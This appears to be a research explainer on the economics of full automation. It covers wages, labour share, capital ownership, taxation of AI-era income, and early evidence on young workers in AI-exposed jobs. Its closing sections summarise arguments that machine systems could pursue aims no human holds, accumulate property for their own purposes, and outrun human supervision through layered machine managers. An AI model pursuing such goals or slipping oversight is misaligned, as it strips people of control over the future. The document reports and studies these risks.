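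Human services also take up customers' time. People who spend an evening watching a human performer give up whatever machines could offer instead, and if the alternative is good enough, they might not attend the performance even if it were free. Trammell thinks most passengers will come to feel this way about taxis with human drivers.

The objection Trammell considers most important is that machines will keep inventing new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because competitors kept inventing alternatives, even though many people still love it and no one else is allowed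 to make it. Human workers have long withstood such competition because nothing else could do what they do, but full automation would remove that advantage.

Imas replies that the two of them are answering different questions. He accepts that the labour share may fall, but argues that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy and employ many of the people who lose other work. These sectors, he notes, already employ nearly 50 million Americans. In a comment below the essay, Trammell answers that the spending of today's billionaires is a poor guide to future spending, because they choose among today's products. The rich have spent more on performers than the poor since the Dark Ages, he argues, yet societies that have since become hundreds of times richer still spend only a tiny share of their income on performers.

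Trammell's argument about the labour share is the stronger one, because new products have prevented the predicted shift for a thousand years. But his evidence is mostly about performers, while Imas's category depends mainly on care and teaching. We don't yet know how many patients and parents would choose a machine that did the job better.

Maintaining wages would require people to spend a much smaller share of their income on human services than maintaining the labour share would. Pay in arts, entertainment and recreation is a little under 0.6% of American GDP. If people spent only 0.6% of their income on human work of any kind, output per person would have to grow a hundredfold for average pay to match today's, assuming a labour share of 60% now. At 20% growth a year, that would take about 25 years. Even then, a handful of famous entertainers might receive most of the money. Trammell thinks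 the simplest models point to higher wages after full automation, though he thinks wages could fall to zero.

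## What happens to pay before everything is automated?

Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, and average pay has risen enormously in that time. Economists explain this with two opposing effects. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it have to compete for the remaining work, which lowers pay (the displacement effect). But the machine also makes products cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more workers for the tasks machines can't yet do, which raises pay (the productivity effect). *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models both effects and finds that AI lowers wages only if it replaces workers far more easily than standard estimates suggest, though those estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people.

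Suppose accountants spend half their time adding up figures and half advising clients, and every client needs both. If software takes over the sums, each accountant can advise twice as many people, and the price per client falls. If the lower price attracts enough new clients, accountants earn more per hour. If it doesn't, some of them have to look for other work.

The same thing can happen to a whole economy. The table uses the task formula from the weak-link models, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and ten machines for every worker. A machine does as much as a person in any task it can do.

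| Tasks automated | Machines per automated task | People per human task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 14 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 10 | – | 11 | 1 | 9% |

With half of the tasks automated, machine work is plentiful and human work is scarce, so an extra worker is very valuable. Concentrating people on the remaining tasks more than triples their pay. The wage peaks when machines do about 70% of tasks. After that, workers crowd into a shrinking list of tasks, and each extra person adds less. At 91%, people are no scarcer than machines and earn the same as a machine. The wage is then back at its starting level, although output has risen elevenfold.

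Autor and Kausik estimate that the United States and the eleven other rich countries they studied are all still at the stage where more automation raises the average wage. In the United States, automation that reduces the labour share by 1% (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. This estimate is less reliable than it looks because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the units in which they measure capital.

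### The race between automation and machine building

The number of machines is fixed in the table, but Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let both automation and the stock of machines grow. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs for the task. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computing, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great deal, even though it feels easy to people. In their model, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and people do the rest. That level rises exponentially, much as computer chips have improved.

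Building more machines raises wages, because human work becomes scarcer by comparison. With a hundred machines per worker instead of ten, the highest wage in the table would be about 30 instead of 4.7, and it would come when machines did 90% of tasks. Automation eventually makes workers too plentiful and investment makes them scarce again, so pay depends on which happens faster.

Suppose hard tasks never run out and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the stock of machines can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run, and their formulas give these results.

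| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to what a machine earns |

Faster automation means faster wage growth up to an automation rate of 9% a year, because investors can supply enough machines for each newly automated task. Above 9%, machines are in short supply, and above 18%, human tasks disappear faster than machines multiply, so wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate has been 1.7% a year in American business since 1950 and about 4% in the computer industry, both well below 9%. But these thresholds depend on how quickly machines can multiply. If their number could grow by only 5% a year, wage growth would peak at an automation rate of 2.5%, and wages would collapse above 5%.

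But if human work can only get so complex, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, tasks too hard for machines eventually run out. In this model, wages then collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within 5, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything, and output eventually grows by 18% a year. In the 5-year case, wages collapse after about three years.

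Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as automation goes from roughly 83% to 91%. Automating those tasks would take 37 years at the historical rate, which leaves plenty of time to build more machines, but only nine years at 7% a year.

A shortage of chips could also lower wages for a while. When software suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, there may be too few chips to run it, so people keep doing much of the work. During the shortage, each additional chip lowers wages. Once chips have replaced everyone in those tasks, additional chips raise wages again, because they increase output that also depends on the tasks people still do.

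Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. If a tenth of income goes to minerals or other fixed resources, wages in the simulation with slow, steady automation peak after about ten years. After 25 years, people earn no more than machines, even though hard tasks never run out. Automating research improves the outlook, and wages can start growing again after a collapse, because better technology also makes workers more productive.

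### How low would wages fall?

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the final wage is 64% below the initial one. Trammell objects that there is no good basis for such a number. By his account, they fit a standard production function to today's economy, then make people and machines increasingly substitutable while holding another parameter fixed. He argues that letting that parameter change would be just as reasonable and could produce an arbitrarily different final wage. He says he confirmed with Korinek that there is no particular justification for holding it fixed.

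The version with ranked tasks reaches full automation by adding tasks to the automated list, but it has a similar problem. It assumes that machines already do 61% of tasks and that one unit of capital can replace one worker. If machines instead do 40% of tasks and replacing a worker takes 5.4 units, the formula can still give exactly the same output, wages and profits today, with a suitable change in general productivity. Full automation then lowers wages by only 17%. We can't tell from current data which version is right. In both versions wages fall unless technology improves, but Trammell's model of robots and equipment shows that other reasonable assumptions can reverse this result.

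### Won't there be new tasks?

Technology has always destroyed some kinds of work and created others, such as writing software. If new tasks keep appearing, people could move to them as machines take over the old ones, and the economy might never run out of work for people.

Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It involves deciding what output one wants, writing a first draft, reading the result, judging it and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before chatbots existed. A machine with all of these abilities could have done the job as soon as the job appeared.

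The historical argument therefore works only while machines lack some human ability that new jobs need. During that time it may work very well. If people can learn unfamiliar work from far fewer examples than AI needs, they will usually be the first to do it, and employers will pay them until machines catch up. Under full automation, machines would also learn new jobs quickly, so people would keep an advantage only in jobs that customers or voters want a person to do, however good the machines are.

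### Who loses when the average rises?

Average pay can rise while most people's pay falls. If a tenth of workers earn ten times as much and everyone else earns half as much, the average rises by 45%:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45

Korinek and Suh describe an extreme version of this. Each worker can handle tasks up to a certain complexity, and once machines pass that level, the worker's pay drops to what a machine earns. The shrinking group of people who can still do harder tasks earns more and more.

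Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers by their relationship to AI instead of by skill. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine programmers, do work that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and also work in the rest of the economy. A third group, which includes nurses and managers, does neither but benefits from AI's help. Suppose the groups are equally large and equally important in production, and AI production needs substitutable and complementary workers equally. From when AI first becomes worth using until it has taken over all the substitutable work outside the AI industry, pay changes as follows.

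| Group | Change in pay |
|---|---|
| Complementary workers | +65% |
| Other workers | +10% |
| Substitutable workers | −45% |
| Average | +10% |

The substitutable workers all still have jobs, and many now help to produce AI. Their pay falls because nobody will pay them more than it costs to have AI do the same work. After this transition, their pay starts rising again along with output. If AI production needed only complementary workers, substitutable workers' pay would keep falling.

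In this model, retraining translators as engineers helps the people who switch, but it doesn't narrow the pay gap between the two groups. Having more engineers makes AI cheaper, and translators' pay falls in step with the price of AI.

The model leaves out ordinary capital, so workers receive all the income, and average pay has to rise with output. It also assumes that people build the AI. If AI could build itself, the engineers would lose their advantage, and AI might replace them too. The model is therefore useful for understanding the transition, but much less useful for understanding its end. *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, by Carpena and Galle, reaches a similar conclusion for partial automation, finding that total income grows but workers in the more exposed occupations may earn less.

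### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most research on AI's effects so far compares occupations by their "exposure", an estimate of how much of their work a language model could do or speed up. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the American payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

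They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

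Firms mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people; departures from exposed jobs did not increase. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it mainly to help with their own work. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic boom would not obviously produce it.

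Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and their own checks weaken the case. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees halves this to 9 points, though that adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they lost after mid-2020 reversed that boom. A large government survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

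Public data are mixed on whether young workers' employment has fallen more in jobs exposed to generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much more young workers' employment had fallen in exposed jobs than in others, and subtracted the same difference for older workers. The relative decline was about 16% in administrative data through 2025 and about 12% in a monthly household survey through September 2026. The survey estimate shrank to an uncertain 2% when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

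They also applied the method to downturns before generative AI. Young workers in the same industries suffered relative declines of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after that of 2008–09, so a gap of this size does not prove that AI played a part. But employment in the exposed industries has not fallen for older workers this time, as it did in the earlier episodes, and the recent decline is unusually large for a period without a recession.

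*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* links surveys of Danish employers and workers to official records, so it can identify which workplaces use AI. Most employers in exposed occupations had started AI projects within two years of ChatGPT's release, and workers widely reported being more productive, but the study found no detectable effect on earnings. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that the same researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard, also found that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling employment among young Danes. The American results may not apply to Denmark, where employers and unions set pay differently, but the Danish evidence shows that rapid adoption doesn't have to affect pay quickly. Carollo and colleagues reviewed the American evidence and call the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed so far.

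### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Weaker demand for workers can lower their pay without reducing employment. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, looked for this in American industries that rely on office and knowledge work. They compared occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th, before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Measure | Relative change in exposed occupations |
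|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Estimated starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Employment | No detectable change |

Advertised and starting pay should change first, because employers rarely cut existing employees' pay. The figures for starting pay are less reliable than those for advertised pay, because the data company Revelio Labs estimates them partly from job titles and other characteristics. Pay fell by about 7.5% in junior positions, including for people over 40, and by 3.2% in mid-level positions, with no clear change in senior positions. The results hold when Azar and colleagues account for remote work and for differences in how the business cycle affects industries or firms.

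Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to move straight from one employer to another. The rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, while moves into lasting unemployment or out of the labour force did not increase. Pay had less influence on whether these workers left their jobs. This suggests they have fewer good alternatives, which lets employers pay them less.

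Less rigorous evidence points the same way. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports on a white paper by economists at the investment firm Apollo, which found that real wages after 2023 grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in barely exposed ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the payroll study, where young people's employment fell but base pay hardly changed, and starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. The studies cover different firms and industries, and ADP's base pay leaves out bonuses and commissions, so each may be missing part of the adjustment. Both sets of results are consistent with employers needing fewer beginners, but we don't yet know whether employers have responded mainly by hiring less or by paying less.

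### How would we recognise the predicted fall?

The American studies report declines in pay only relative to pay in other jobs. If pay rises by 1% in exposed jobs and 6% elsewhere, a study like Azar's will show a decline of about 5%, although nobody earns less. If pay fell by a fifth in every occupation, the same method would show no decline. It can detect workers moving between occupations, but it could miss the general fall in wages that Christiano predicted.

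A falling labour share isn't a reliable sign either. In the first table, it falls from 100% to 65% while wages rise almost fivefold, then keeps falling as wages collapse. A better sign would be average real pay falling for several years, without a recession, while output per worker rises. This has not happened so far.

Pay in the jobs least exposed to automation would also help distinguish an ordinary reshuffle from a shortage of human tasks. In a reshuffle, people who can't find office work become electricians or carers, and pay in those jobs holds up because a richer population spends more on their services. If too few human tasks were left, the newcomers would push down pay in those jobs too, and experienced workers would suffer along with beginners. The evidence in late 2026 looks more like a reshuffle that is hard on beginners, although the drop in moves between employers is a warning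 that exposed workers aren't finding better jobs elsewhere.

Even a general fall in pay might not be permanent. In Korinek and Suh's fourth simulation, machines rapidly take over a large share of tasks, but many hard ones remain. Wages collapse as quickly as they do on the way to full automation. Around the ninth year, they begin to recover because investors have built enough machines to make human work scarce again. During the first few years, we could not tell from wage data alone whether the economy was heading for full automation or for this kind of recovery.

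## If wages are no longer the main income, who receives the output?

Christiano hoped that people would stay fairly rich after their wages collapsed, because they would own some of the machines. Whether they would stay rich depends on how many people own machines when wages fall and how fast the economy grows.

Suppose output is $100,000 per household and workers receive 60% of it in equal wages. One household has no savings and lives on its wage of $60,000. Another earns the same wage and owns half as much capital as the average household, which brings in a further $20,000. The workers' share of output then falls to 5% over ten years.

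| | Today | After ten years at 2% growth | After ten years at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per household | $100,000 | $122,000 | $619,000 |
| Income without savings | $60,000 | $6,100 | $31,000 |
| Income with savings | $80,000 | $64,000 | $325,000 |

At 2% growth, both households become poorer. At 20%, the household with savings becomes four times as rich while the other loses half its income. Wages return to $60,000 only once output has grown twelvefold, which takes almost 14 years at 20% growth.

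The household with savings also has to reinvest as much as other owners do. If it kept its capital constant while everyone else's grew with the economy, its income after ten years of fast growth would be about $78,000, slightly less than today.

### Who owns the machines?

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that American households hold in public companies. The next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorest half own 1%. If people owned all capital in these proportions and everyone earned the same wage, income would divide as follows.

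| Group | Share of income when labour receives 60% | When labour receives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 22% | 51% |
| Next 9% | 21% | 38% |
| Next 40% | 26% | 8% |
| Poorest half | 30% | 3.5% |

Output would have to grow about ninefold before the poorest half were as well off as before, which takes 12 years at 20% growth.

The table overstates how unequally Americans own capital today, because many more people own homes than own large numbers of shares. But Trammell and Patel expect a cheap house to gain little from automation, since it isn't used to make robots, chips or energy. Most of its value doesn't come from land either. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

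Ordinary savers may be unable to invest in the companies that gain most. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and mostly sell their shares to founders, employees and large investors.

### Why a fortune might last

In a companion essay on capital accumulation, Christiano asked why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had so little predictable effect on today's world. In the simplest model, someone who owns 1% of the world's resources and reinvests everything will still own about 1% centuries later, if everyone else does the same. Christiano thought this model fails mainly because the most important resources are people, and nobody can own the next generation. Machine workers would remove many of the obstacles to holding on to a share of the world's wealth over centuries.

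| Why fortunes have lost influence | What machines might change |
|---|---|
| Children and employees have their own aims | Owners could give machines their own aims |
| Most income goes to workers, so 1% of capital earns only about 0.3% of world output | An owner of 1% of all resources would also own 1% of the machine workforce |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines might gain political representation and protect the aims they share with their owners |
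| Owners die, and their successors manage the money differently | The same machine manager, or copies of it, could stay in charge indefinitely |

Christiano considered wealth dedicated to a purpose as well as family wealth. A fortune devoted to a religion or a charity could keep serving that cause long after its founder died. He thought it plausible, but far from certain, that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrived would then persist for a very long time.

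The political part of the argument is the weakest, because a government could tax a fortune long before any machine could vote. The argument also assumes that owners can reliably choose their machines' goals.

Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion without assuming that machines inherit anyone's aims. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so extra capital lowered its own return and raised wages. Under full automation, extra capital would no longer have these equalizing effects.

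Small differences in saving would then lead to large differences in wealth. If two equal fortunes grew by 20% and 15% a year, the first would be eight times as large as the second after 50 years. Today young people can catch up by saving part of their wages, and founders of new companies can overtake old families. Neither would be possible if machines did all the jobs and started all the companies. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to use trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money.

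American law already makes it easy to keep wealth in a family for generations. The ALI Adviser's *Inheritance in an Unequal Age* describes how many states have abolished an old rule that limited how long a trust could last, so trusts can now control payments to descendants for hundreds of years. Galle (2026) estimates in *Taxing Dynasties* that trusts permanently exempt from taxes on inherited wealth hold at least $4.1 trillion. Between 80% and 90% of what rich families have set aside for their heirs will probably never be subject to the estate tax.

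Charitable foundations could grow without limit too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but they would still grow quickly if those assets earned 20% a year.

### When owners no longer need workers' savings

Workers now help pay for automation, for instance when their pension funds buy shares. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without this money. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income generated by equipment and machine workers cover all the investment further automation requires.

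Suppose output is 100, automation requires investment of 20 a year, and owners save 30% of their income. Breakaway happens once owners receive two thirds of output:

0.30 × 67 = 20

People still earn a third of all income at this point, and may still do many essential tasks. Automation can bring breakaway closer even if it shrinks the economy. For example, if owners save 30% of their income, and output falls from 100 to 98 while their share rises from 60% to 70%, their savings rise from 18 to 20.6.

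Companies have a financial reason to offer workers a stake in new machines until breakaway, after which they can manage without workers' money. Edhan and Hellman find that investors may rely less on that money even before breakaway, because they expect wages to shrink. If so, people without capital would do best to acquire some before full automation, while they still have wages to save.

Some human jobs could last until automation is nearly complete. In the model, a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If every job has ten such tasks and machines can do 99% of tasks, about 10% of jobs still need a person (1 − 0.99^10). Pay in those jobs could rise while total labour income shrank, but that wouldn't help people who had lost their jobs.

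### Does the labour share have to fall so far?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme outcome, since capital's share of income could rise to 70% and then stop. The labour share would approach zero only if people and machines were perfect substitutes or capital kept growing faster than wages forever.

Capital can grow indefinitely only if machines keep earning enough to satisfy savers. If new models make equipment lose 30% of its value each year, and savers want another 3% for waiting, a machine must earn 33% of its price every year. Binder's estimates suggest that machines in an early robot economy could earn this much, but nobody can show that they could keep doing so after land and materials became scarce.

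Albrecht's objection matters less for the distribution of income than for the theory. With a labour share of 30%, the poorest half in the earlier table would receive 16% of income instead of 30%, so output would have to double for their income to stay the same. Trammell similarly argues, in the Forethought essay on whether labour is a luxury, that most people would be little better off if the labour share settled just below 5% instead of at zero.

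### Why redistribution could become easier

The first difficulty for governments is that taxes on wages would raise very little. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such taxes could raise, as a share of output:

labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. With ε = 0.5, the most a tax on wages can raise drops from 46% of output when wages make up 60% of output to 4.9% when they make up 5%. American governments currently collect about 25% of GDP in taxes.

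But fast growth would also make supporting people much cheaper relative to output. Paying every household $60,000 a year, the average wage in the first example, would cost 60% of output today. After ten years of 20% growth it would cost 10%, and after twenty years 1.6%. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) therefore suggests giving workers "a small sliver" of the rising output. At 2% growth, the payments would still cost almost half of output after ten years.

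During the transition, governments could also tax the workers who gain from AI. Jackson and Kanik show that such a tax can leave every group of workers better off. In the earlier example from their model, machine-learning engineers gained 65% and translators lost 45%. A 27% tax on the engineers would restore the translators' pay and still leave the engineers 20% better off than before.

High taxes on wages discourage work, which is a major reason governments don't redistribute more. If machines did the work, this reason would largely disappear. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that the best level of taxation could rise. Trammell and Patel add that people tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages, so voters may be more willing to tax it.

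### Taxing capital or spending

A tax on capital still discourages saving, and in a robot economy saving drives growth. With a return of 23% and impatience of 3%, the interest-rate formula used earlier gives growth of 20% a year. A tax of half the return would leave 11.5% and reduce growth to 8.5%. After twenty years, output would be 5 times its starting level instead of 38 times. A 5% tax would reduce growth only to about 19%, so governments could support people with little loss of growth, but they could not equalise wealth without slowing growth substantially.

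Albrecht warns that capital taxes would also hurt workers while wages still matter. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, a 50% tax means the return before tax must double. Companies then use less equipment, and each worker produces less. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, wages eventually fall by 29%. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they would end up 12% worse off. This objection weakens as wages become a smaller part of people's income.

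Korinek and Lockwood prefer a tax on consumption because it doesn't penalise waiting to spend. Suppose an owner can spend $100 now or invest it at 20% for ten years.

| | Spend now | Spend in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $619 |
| Half of all spending | $50 | $310 |
| Half of each year's return | $100 | $259 |

Under the tax on spending, an owner who waits can still buy 6.2 times as much. Consumption taxes are also familiar, although one would need a rate of about 37.5% to raise all of today's American tax revenue.

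Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would be efficient in a fully automated economy. They still want higher taxes on larger fortunes, because owners who spend little would pay little consumption tax and keep accumulating wealth and power. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances. People seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving less than taxing money people would use themselves.

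In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz doubts that the very rich would still be dying by then. He also asks why anyone with a long, comfortable life should mind that someone else owns a galaxy, though he accepts that great wealth can turn into power. Much of this disagreement is about whether policy should prevent poverty or limit inequality. Preventing poverty requires far lower taxes than limiting inequality does.

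### Capital can move

Capital can leave a country more easily than people can, and full automation would make it even more mobile. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital and one raises its taxes. If owners then send all new investment to the other, that country will have twice as much capital as the first in about a decade if returns are 5% a year, or in a year at most if returns are 100%. Robot factories also would not need skilled local workers, so a tax haven with few people could become a large economy.

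Trammell and Patel therefore think that a strong capital tax would require international agreement. Agreement might be hard to reach, because a country that refused to join could attract enough investment to outgrow the others.

A land tax could prevent poverty if growth were fast and the government could collect nearly all of the income from land. Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Trammell and Patel consider a land tax insufficient because natural resources earn only about 5% of income, and they are right if the aim is to limit inequality. But in the first example, 5% of output after ten years of 20% growth would pay every household $31,000 a year.

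Taxes on AI itself are less promising as a source of income. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a tax on computing hardware discourages people from building productive machines. They would rather tax the AI services that consumers buy, for instance by charging for each token (a small unit of text that an AI model processes), and exempt businesses. But in the 2026 model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a token tax would eventually raise almost nothing, because hardware is scarcer than AI software and the software's share of output shrinks towards zero.

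Some economists propose such taxes to change what companies do. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a flat tax on profits doesn't affect the decision to automate. If a company would earn $10 million with robots and $8 million without them, a 25% tax leaves $7.5 million and $6 million, so robots remain more profitable. A charge for each robot can reverse the decision. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

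### Shares or cash?

Governments could also acquire part of the capital before it becomes so valuable. They could hold it in a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the whole population, or give each person their own stake, which is called universal basic capital. Companies could voluntarily promise to share exceptionally large profits, an arrangement known as a windfall clause.

If a public fund owned 10% of all capital, it would earn about $59,000 per household after ten years of 20% growth. If other owners reinvested 30% of their income, the fund would have to do the same to keep its share, which would leave $41,000 to pay out. Korinek and Lockwood see such funds as insurance. The funds would pay little if AI fell short of expectations and a great deal if it replaced workers, which is also when governments would lose most of their revenue from wages. But the fund would have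 to own the right companies, and shares would cost far more once investors expected full automation.

A capital tax that finances a basic income can distribute income exactly as universal basic capital would, provided the payments rise with total capital income, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. A fixed payment of $20,000 would fall from 20% of output per household to 3% after ten years of 20% annual growth. With basic capital, people's income rises automatically, but they can sell their shares and lose that income permanently. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people spend such assets.

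Governments could pay cash only to people who work, as some do now. Korinek and Lockwood report that this makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to work, such as friendships or structure to the day. Otherwise people would be better off receiving the same money and choosing for themselves whether to work.

All of these proposals require a government that can collect taxes or protect public property, and Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong to take this for granted. He also questions whether people would keep owning the machines, since AI systems that could hold property might earn higher returns than people and eventually own nearly everything. If AI systems used those resources for their own purposes, a tax on human consumption would miss most of the economy. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the capital that AI systems control. In their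 simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

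## Why might human values not be the only ones shaping the future?

Taxes and public funds can distribute what machines produce, but they don't determine the purposes that output serves. Christiano's third claim is that people may gradually stop being the only ones who decide those purposes. He argues for this in five steps.

1. Most of the forces that shape the future have no aim. An asteroid may hit the Earth, continents drift, and bottles pile up in landfills because people keep throwing bottles away.
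2. Human preferences are the great exception. People act to bring about the outcomes they want, and their efforts matter more as they become more capable.
3. Automating decisions can create a second source of aims, because the machines that make the decisions may pursue goals that no human holds.
4. People can't closely supervise machines that do the work of trillions of workers, so most machines would act on their own.
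5. Most people would do little to stop this.

If all five are right, human values will be one of several influences on the future. Christiano did not think this had to be bad. Machines might serve human interests, share human values or have other values worth having. But they might also fill the future with things that people find worthless.

Christiano illustrated the worry with PepsiCo. Today it would be surprising if the company came to control 30% of the world's resources and used them for a corporate mission that interested no human, because PepsiCo is a group of people working together and the law requires them to serve other people. If machines ran the company and simply maximised its profit, it could still be useful, because it would have to sell things that somebody wanted. But it could also campaign for new laws, develop technologies and reshape other organisations in pursuit of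 profit, even if nobody alive cared about that profit. Society might insist that such companies pursue profit only where this benefits people, but Christiano thought that sounded complicated and made no confident prediction either way.

### Have people ever steered the future?

Farming began to replace hunting and gathering about ten thousand years ago because farming societies could feed more people and so displaced their neighbours. Nobody planned this change or the states, slavery and epidemics that spread with it, and it happened whether or not people liked it. If competition has shaped history this much, human preferences have never been as powerful as Christiano suggests, and people have less influence to lose to machines.

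However, the competitors were all groups of people. A society that couldn't keep its members alive and working eventually failed, so the winners had to meet some basic human needs. Fully automated organisations would not have to meet even those needs to compete.

Companies and states already pursue goals that few of their members hold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing government policy and public attitudes, though presumably few of its employees wanted more people to get cancer. Christiano saw such organisations as the "feeble beginnings" of a force that competes with human preferences. We don't know how they would behave without employees who can object, resign or talk to journalists.

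### Competition between minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), ten years before Christiano's essay. Bostrom asked what would happen if competition decided which kinds of minds became common. Digital minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that did it better, until no conscious being remained. Or minds might stay conscious but give up art, humour and play. People may have evolved a taste for these activities partly because they display talents that are hard to fake. If minds could prove their abilities more easily in other ways, those that still spent time on music would fall behind those that only worked.

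Suppose 99% of the world's resources belong to owners who spend part of their income on things they enjoy, and whose wealth grows by 15% a year. The other 1% belongs to agents that reinvest everything and grow their wealth by 20% a year. The two groups would be equally rich after about 108 years. At growth rates of 1.5% and 2%, this would take more than 900 years. Explosive growth would therefore make selection for agents that reinvest more a much more urgent problem. The owners could keep up by reinvesting more, but they would have to give up the things they enjoy.

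Bostrom's scenarios do not require a machine to turn against anyone. He thought preventing them might require a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that could set rules for everyone. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn still warned in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that evolution could take undesirable directions that only effective global coordination could prevent.

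### Supervising seven trillion workers

Christiano asked readers to imagine a minority of 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. Even if everyone on Earth supervised machines for eight hours a day, each machine worker would get 29 seconds of attention a day in the first case and 3 seconds in the second. Trammell and Korinek's 10 million virtual researchers would grow to 7 trillion in about 16 years if the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months.

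An owner could keep a huge machine workforce as servants without watching every machine, as a chief executive runs a company without watching every employee. The owner would supervise a few machine managers, who would supervise the rest. If each manager directs ten subordinates, three layers are enough for a thousand workers. This works only if the managers faithfully carry out what the owner intends. If each layer carries out 95% of what the layer above intended, three layers preserve 86% of the owner's intentions, and at 80% per layer they preserve about half.

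Economists call it a principal-agent problem when a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to act for them but can't see everything the agent knows and does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics and law of such relationships to AI systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Companies already offer these systems as personal assistants and virtual co-workers.

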